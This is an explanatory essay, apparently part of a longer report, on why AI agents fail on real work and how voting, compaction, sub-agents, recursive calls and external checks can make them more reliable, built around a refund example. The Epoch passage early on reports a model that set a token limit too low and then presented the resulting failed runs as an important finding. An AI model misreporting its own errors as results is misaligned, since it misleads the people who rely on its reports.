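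Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and nearly all the same problems appeared, so the harness probably doesn't explain them. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, so it's unclear whether it could have recognised a good one.

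Epoch found similar lapses of judgement in its tests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The problem persists in newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, and none met the standard for employees.

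### What companies see after release

Companies that use agents rarely publish the agents' failure rates. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents had needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks they completed successfully. A count of completed tasks would not have shown those interventions.

Surveys offer rougher evidence. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked companies that deploy autonomous agents whether they let the agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or plan to within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share saying yes fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. The August survey had 140 respondents, some of whom used no agents. The two surveys sampled different groups of self-selected VentureBeat readers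 and panel members, so the fall may not reflect the wider market.

In the same August survey, 61 per cent of companies that test before release said that at least one AI feature had passed their tests and then failed customers within the past year. This shows that tests miss some problems, but not how often, because the figure also depends on how many features each company released. If each tested feature had only a 5 per cent chance of failing customers, 64 per cent of companies that released 20 features would have at least one failure.

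### How developers test now

Developers increasingly run each task several times. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports. Its average success rate could be between 62.5 and 91 per cent, depending on how its failures are spread across the questions.

Repeated runs don't show how an agent handles unfamiliar cases, so Princeton also recommends generating variants of each task, as its own study did. It advises repeating tests regularly to catch a service that gets worse without an announcement.

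A developer can make benchmark tasks more realistic by replaying production traffic, which means running a new version on saved requests from real customers. This works well for a single reply but is harder with an agent, because the saved record contains only the results of the original agent's actions. If the old agent looked up the customer's order first and the new one looks up the gift card, there may be no saved result to return. The developer then needs a copy of the shop's database as it was when the request arrived.

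In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first, so a fault harms fewer people. Staged releases catch common failures far better than rare ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a workflow's failure rate has risen from 2 to 3 per cent, a developer needs about 3,800 runs of that workflow on each version. If the workflow accounts for 0.03 per cent of traffic, collecting those runs takes nearly 13 million requests per version. A shop that uses an agent for refunds would do better to write several dozen unusual refund cases and test the agent on them before release.

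Developers also need to test the exact build that customers will use, because tests on internal builds can miss faults, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026.

### Measurement or agent

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough way to separate measurement error from agent failure. A company relying on the AI judge would expect GPT-5.5 to complete about 18 of every 100 freelance projects, but people would accept only about six. The difference of 12 projects is measurement error, which better grading would remove from the forecast without changing the agent. The 94 projects that people reject are real failures of the agent and the software around it.

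Whether failures come from the benchmark or the agent depends on the kind of work. On software repairs with automatic tests, many of the remaining failures may come from the benchmark, as they did in the problems that OpenAI audited. On open-ended work, most failures seem to come from the agent. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents time, money, working tools and criticism that identified many of the main faults, but the agents still wrote poor papers. Measurement errors mostly explain why benchmark scores overstate the results companies get, but much of the finished work still isn't good enough to use because of the agents' own weaknesses.

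## Whether engineering around the model can make it reliable

If agents' own weaknesses cause most failures on open-ended work, a company can wait for a better model or build software that catches the current model's mistakes. Engineers often get reliable results from unreliable parts. Computers, for example, send data over noisy lines by adding extra bits that reveal errors. Optimists expect the same approach to work for agents. The strongest evidence for this view comes from a puzzle, so their case depends heavily on how much of that success carries over to work such as refunds.

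### A million moves without an error

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did it without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, whereas the thinking models in Shojaee and colleagues' tests failed at seven or eight disks.

Their system makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replies with one move and the resulting position. The strategy requires no planning. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Since no call includes the rest of the history, the model can't lose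 its place in a long text or copy its own earlier mistakes.

The system calls the model several times for each move and accepts the first answer to lead every other by three votes. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, since these are often signs that the model has become confused. About one in 1,000 answers of up to roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in ten longer answers. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them and the malformed ones reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. This matters because repeated errors can outvote the correct answer.

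### The voting rule

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are identical. This is the worst case, because different wrong answers would split the votes against the right one. Voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead.

If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes. Any particular sequence of those votes has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Changing every vote in the sequence to its opposite makes the wrong answer win, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever w is, so the right answer is that many times as likely to win overall. The chance of an error is therefore

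(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99, this is about one in a million for k = 3 and one in a hundred million for k = 4. Increasing k from 3 to 4 raises the chance of a perfect run over the whole 20-disk puzzle from 34 to 99 per cent.

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. For a 95 per cent chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

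| Accuracy of one answer | Lead needed | Answers per move | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10 million |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |

GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough that a lead of three votes sufficed. At 99 per cent accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about 99 times as long. As accuracy approaches 50 per cent, the number of votes needed grows without limit.

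The steps also have to be small. A model that gets 99 per cent of moves right would write a correct list of 1,000 moves about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote on whole lists would almost never include two matching correct answers.

### When the copies agree on the wrong answer

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that someone has already divided the task into steps, and that a program can check whether two answers match. The Tower of Hanoi nearly meets all three conditions.

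Meyerson and colleagues tested whether the model's errors were independent by running it twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and no move was wrong both times. But in the full run, one move needed 18 votes. In the published wrong answers to that move, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack, which the prompt listed first, for the top one.

The same method does much worse on Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, also supplied a strategy and made a separate call for each move, but OpenAI's o4-mini failed beyond 11 checkers of each colour, even though the puzzle with 12 takes only 168 moves. Most moves were easy, but in a few positions the model was wrong more than half the time, typically because it left out one checker from a long row of the same colour.

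Voting makes errors more likely when the model is wrong more often than it is right. If each answer has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the wrong answer 77 per cent of the time. Requiring a lead of ten raises that to 98 per cent.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy gives the model slightly more context. When its answers disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position or the one before it. The system keeps only the answers that match the moves already made, and chooses the next move by a vote among them. With this method, o4-mini solved 76 per cent of puzzles with 13 checkers and, oddly, 56 per cent of those with 12. Each 13-checker puzzle took about seven million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. Different positions were also hard for different models, so a vote among several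 models might work better than one among copies of the same model.

A shop could use voting before its refund agent acts. The harness would collect several proposed tool calls, compare their arguments and run only the most common one, so the customer isn't refunded more than once. This works for arguments such as an order number or an amount, but it's harder for a message to the customer, since two good replies can differ in every sentence.

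### Summaries and what they lose

Most work doesn't divide into a million identical moves, so an agent has to carry information from one step to the next. In long runs it usually does this through compaction, which replaces the prompt with a shorter one containing the original instructions, a summary written by a model and perhaps the latest messages. At the next compaction, the model summarises that summary along with whatever has happened since.

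*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) identifies the basic weakness, which is that the model writes the summary before it is clear what later steps will need. During the refund, a summary might leave out the coupon because the customer has only asked about the items so far. Later compactions work from that summary, so they can't recover the missing coupon.

How much this matters depends on where the agent's progress is stored. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that over successive compactions, agents did worse on search tasks but better on coding tasks, while results on workspace tasks went up and down. The amount of history to summarise grew in all three, so length alone can't explain the difference. A coding agent can reopen the files it has edited, but a search agent may have no record of a rejected lead outside its history.

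A summary can also contain things that never happened. If it wrongly records that the customer has confirmed the refund, the agent may never ask her. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined summaries written by GPT-5.6 Luna and found that the share of unsupported entries was highest at the first compaction and declined afterwards, as earlier summaries became a source for later ones. The decline may not mean the summaries became more accurate, because an invented entry in one summary can appear to support the same entry in the next.

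Even with the right facts, an agent may misjudge how much of a task it has completed. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) stopped agents at fixed points and sampled 24 possible next actions with a summary, with only the most recent text, and with the full history. The results suggest that agents can lose track of their progress as well as facts, though the experiments don't fully separate the two.

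Compacting an agent's history at better times can help. In *AutoCompact* (2026), a coding agent learns to compact when it finishes a stage of work, instead of waiting until its context window is nearly full. The original task stays in the prompt word for word. When the researchers ignored the trained agent's requests to compact, its pass rate fell, so the compaction itself was useful.

Removing irrelevant text from an agent's context can also improve its work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites gains of up to 46 per cent for agents with small models on app, office and question-answering tasks, though it cautions that this may not apply to coding. It also notes that when an agent fails after its context is compacted, the compaction isn't necessarily the cause.

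### Notes that the software fills in

An agent can also keep its progress in a file outside the context window. For the refund, the file might have fields for the items, the amount paid, the gift card and the customer's confirmation. Unlike a summary, it keeps each value until something changes it, and ordinary software can check whether a field is empty.

What the notes contain and how the agent writes them both matter, since free-form memory helped none of the ten models in Khanal and colleagues' tests on long tasks. It is safer for the harness to copy the amount and the order number directly from the database. The agent then can't record them incorrectly, and it spends no steps writing them down.

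### Folding and sub-agents

Context folding lets an agent work on part of a task in a temporary branch. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave an agent two extra tools. "Branch" starts a subtask with its own instructions, and "return" ends it and replaces its steps in the history with a short report. The refund agent could open a branch to search the shop's policy, read twenty pages there and return with one rule.

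Sun and colleagues compared this with ordinary summaries and with keeping the full history, using a model with 36 billion weights. The folding and summary agents could read about 33,000 tokens at a time, and the full-history agent about 328,000:

| Method | Research questions, before training | Research questions, after training | Software repairs, before training | Software repairs, after training |
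|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Summaries | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Folding, same training as the others | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Folding, special training | 42.0% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

Without training, folding did worse than keeping the full history. Agents filled the main history with long searches, or finished a subtask and carried on working in the same branch. The special training penalised both behaviours. When trained the same way as the other methods, folding performed about as well as full history, since its 2.7-point lead on research questions amounts to four questions out of 150. Its clearest advantage is getting similar results with a context window one-tenth the size. GPT-5 with the full history scored 79.3 and 71.8 per cent, so using a stronger model helped more than any of these methods.

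Sub-agents also keep the main agent's history short. The main agent writes instructions for other agents, which work in their own context windows, often at the same time, and send back reports. But an agent that sees only part of a job may not know what matters in the rest of it. If the main agent asks for "the price of the order" and doesn't mention the coupon, a sub-agent can correctly report $120, leading the main agent to refund too much.

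Such misunderstandings are common. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues analysed seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. The systems often did only minimally better than a single agent. About 42 per cent of the failures came from specification and design problems, such as ambiguous roles, and another 37 per cent came from poor communication between agents.

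### Models that call themselves

A summary doesn't help much when the answer depends on every line of a long document. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes software that keeps the document outside the context window, as a variable in a programming environment. The software gives the model only the document's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code to inspect parts of the text, and the code can call a model on each part. The results are stored in other variables, so the main model never has to read them all at once.

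For example, the model could find every complaint about gift cards in 10,000 customer messages by writing a loop that sends 50 messages at a time to a copy of itself. Ordinary code would then combine the 200 answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on parts of the text:

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Recursive, one level | Recursive, three levels |
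|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research in 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction, because Zhang and colleagues used the even smaller GPT-5-nano to write the summaries to save money. Much of the gain on long inputs came from storing the text outside the context window. A standard coding agent, OpenCode, scored 94.0 on the research questions when it could read the documents from files, but only 4.8 on comparing pairs, where the recursive calls clearly helped.

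Recursion works less well with a model that makes more coding errors. Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 on the code questions without recursive calls and 44.0 with three levels of recursion, because a syntax error at one level spoiled the levels above. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduced the method with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, describes redundant calls, broken formats and runaway token use. The cost is hard to predict even with GPT-5. The median recursive run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which the model had difficulty finding an answer raised the average above it.

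### Checking the result

All the methods so far try to prevent errors. Another approach is to check for errors after the agent acts. A refund agent can reread the order after the return and compare it with what the customer confirmed. This catches a return that includes only two of the three items. Rereading the order before retrying a call that timed out also makes it safer to retry, because the first call may still have gone through and a second could pay the customer twice.

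Ordinary software can enforce some rules without using a model. A program can refuse any refund larger than the amount paid, or any return without a recorded "yes" from the customer. Coding agents routinely benefit from such checks because they can run a test, read the error and try again.

External checks can greatly improve a model's success rate. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel plans that must meet many requirements at once, GPT-4 succeeded only 0.6 per cent of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models reached about 10 per cent, and that the best system with external verifiers and critics reached about 65 per cent. These results are from 2024, so newer models probably need less help.

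An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose an agent gets 90 per cent of refunds right, so the odds that a refund is right are 9 to 1, and a checker approves 95 per cent of correct refunds and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Approval multiplies the odds by 95/5, or 19, which makes them 171 to 1, so about 99.4 per cent of approved refunds are correct. If a second, independent checker of the same quality also approves, the figure rises to 99.97 per cent. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues on these grounds that a good checker usually helps far more than extra votes.

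A check at the end of a task comes too late for mistakes that can't be undone. The shop may be able to cancel a gift-card payment that the customer hasn't spent, but it can't unsend an email. Agents should take irreversible actions last, and the harness should save the earlier state wherever it can. For the refund, the test of the amount has to run before the return call, because the shop allows only one return per order.

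### When the checker has the same blind spot

The calculation above assumes that the second checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If both are copies of the agent's own model, they may well make the same ones.

Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 refunds wrong, eight because it copied a number incorrectly and two because it misunderstood the policy on coupons. A copy of the model checking the refunds might catch all eight copying errors but approve the other two, because it reads the policy the same way. Two of the 92 approved refunds would then be wrong, and adding ten more copies wouldn't help. *Odds Law* likewise argues that voting among copies of one solver can't get below the error rate they share.

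Agents have trouble even recognising their own successes. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2026 test of ten leading agents in which more attempts didn't reliably help, because the agents couldn't tell which attempts had worked. Checking the result with a different model, a program or a database record is more likely to catch what the agent missed.

The customer also checks the agent's work, but she is biased. If the agent should offer her $100, she will probably object to $80 but may accept $120.

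### When to hand over to a person

A shop can also have the agent pass difficult cases to its staff. In principle, the agent should do this whenever the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of a review. If a review costs $3 and a wrong refund costs the shop $60, the agent should hand over every case with more than a 5 per cent chance of error.

But the agent has to estimate that chance, and the most accurate agent in Princeton's tests was barely able to distinguish its successes from its failures. Rules based on the request itself are safer. The shop could send staff every refund that involves an expired coupon, exceeds $200 or has no matching rule in the policy, regardless of the agent's confidence.

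A person asked to check an agent's long transcript may miss the error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a way to give the reviewer a list of specific doubts instead. A model looks for errors in the whole solution, splits it in two, looks again in each half, and continues until the pieces are small. Three rounds of splitting give up to 15 overlapping pieces to search. The reviewer can then judge particular claims, such as "the refund ignores the coupon", although the list will still omit any error that the model can't recognise.

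### Too many checks

Added structure can make an agent less reliable. If each of the refund's twelve steps has a check that wrongly rejects good work 5 per cent of the time, 46 per cent of flawless runs will stop at least once. Staff then have to handle refunds that had nothing wrong with them, and a developer may respond by loosening the checks until they catch very few errors.

Extra structure can also force a task into the wrong shape. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems, with and without their recursive system. It raised the overall score but did great damage in two subjects, until they added instructions on how to divide the problems:

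| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive system | Recursive system with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

The model and the software were the same in the last two columns, so a large part of the gain came from people who already knew how to break the problems down.

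### Workflows that nobody has written

This is the most serious objection for rare tasks, because their rarity is why nobody has written the steps. Suppose a developer needs eight hours to design and test a procedure for refunds with gift cards and expired coupons. If the shop gets three such requests a month and each takes a member of staff ten minutes, the procedure will take 16 months to save the eight hours spent on it. For a request that comes up once a year, it would take 48 years.

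The model may be able to write the procedure itself. Meyerson and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment on multiplication. Agents proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, other agents voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the parts were easy. It multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95 per cent accuracy. The result is encouraging, but multiplication has well-known methods and a single right answer. GPT-5.2's results without instructions suggest that models still choose poor ways to divide some problems.

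A more practical answer is to write checks for the steps that rare workflows share with common ones. Limiting the refund amount and reading the order back after a change protect every return, including kinds the shop has never seen. The shop writes these checks only once and doesn't have to predict the whole sequence of steps.

### The refund with these safeguards

A well-engineered version of the twelve-step refund would keep the important facts in a separate record, calculate the amount with a program and compare the final order with the customer's request. It would prevent most of the failures that have come up so far, but each remedy has a limit:

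| Possible failure | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds the list price of $120 | A program limits the refund to the amount paid | The payment record is wrong |
| It forgets the gift card after compaction | The harness keeps the card's number in a record | She has two cards, and the record contains the wrong one |
| The return call times out | The agent reads the order before it tries again | The order takes a few minutes to show the return |
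| Only two of the three items go through | The harness compares the order with her request | The shop allows one return, so staff must fix it |
| It opens an unwanted complaint | The shop removes that tool | It can't open a complaint for a customer who needs one |
| It wrongly promises a new coupon | Staff approve any refund with an expired coupon | Another unusual rule has no such safeguard |

The safeguards work best on facts that a program can look up, such as an amount or an order number, and help less with judgement. If the policy doesn't explain what happens to a coupon that expires before a return, several copies of the model may give the same answer, one that the shop's manager would reject. The final order would match the agent's plan, and every automatic check would pass.

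Once staff have seen that mistake, they can add a rule for it in an afternoon, but they can't write one for a request nobody has thought of, such as a return from a customer who paid with a gift card and then gave the card to her sister.
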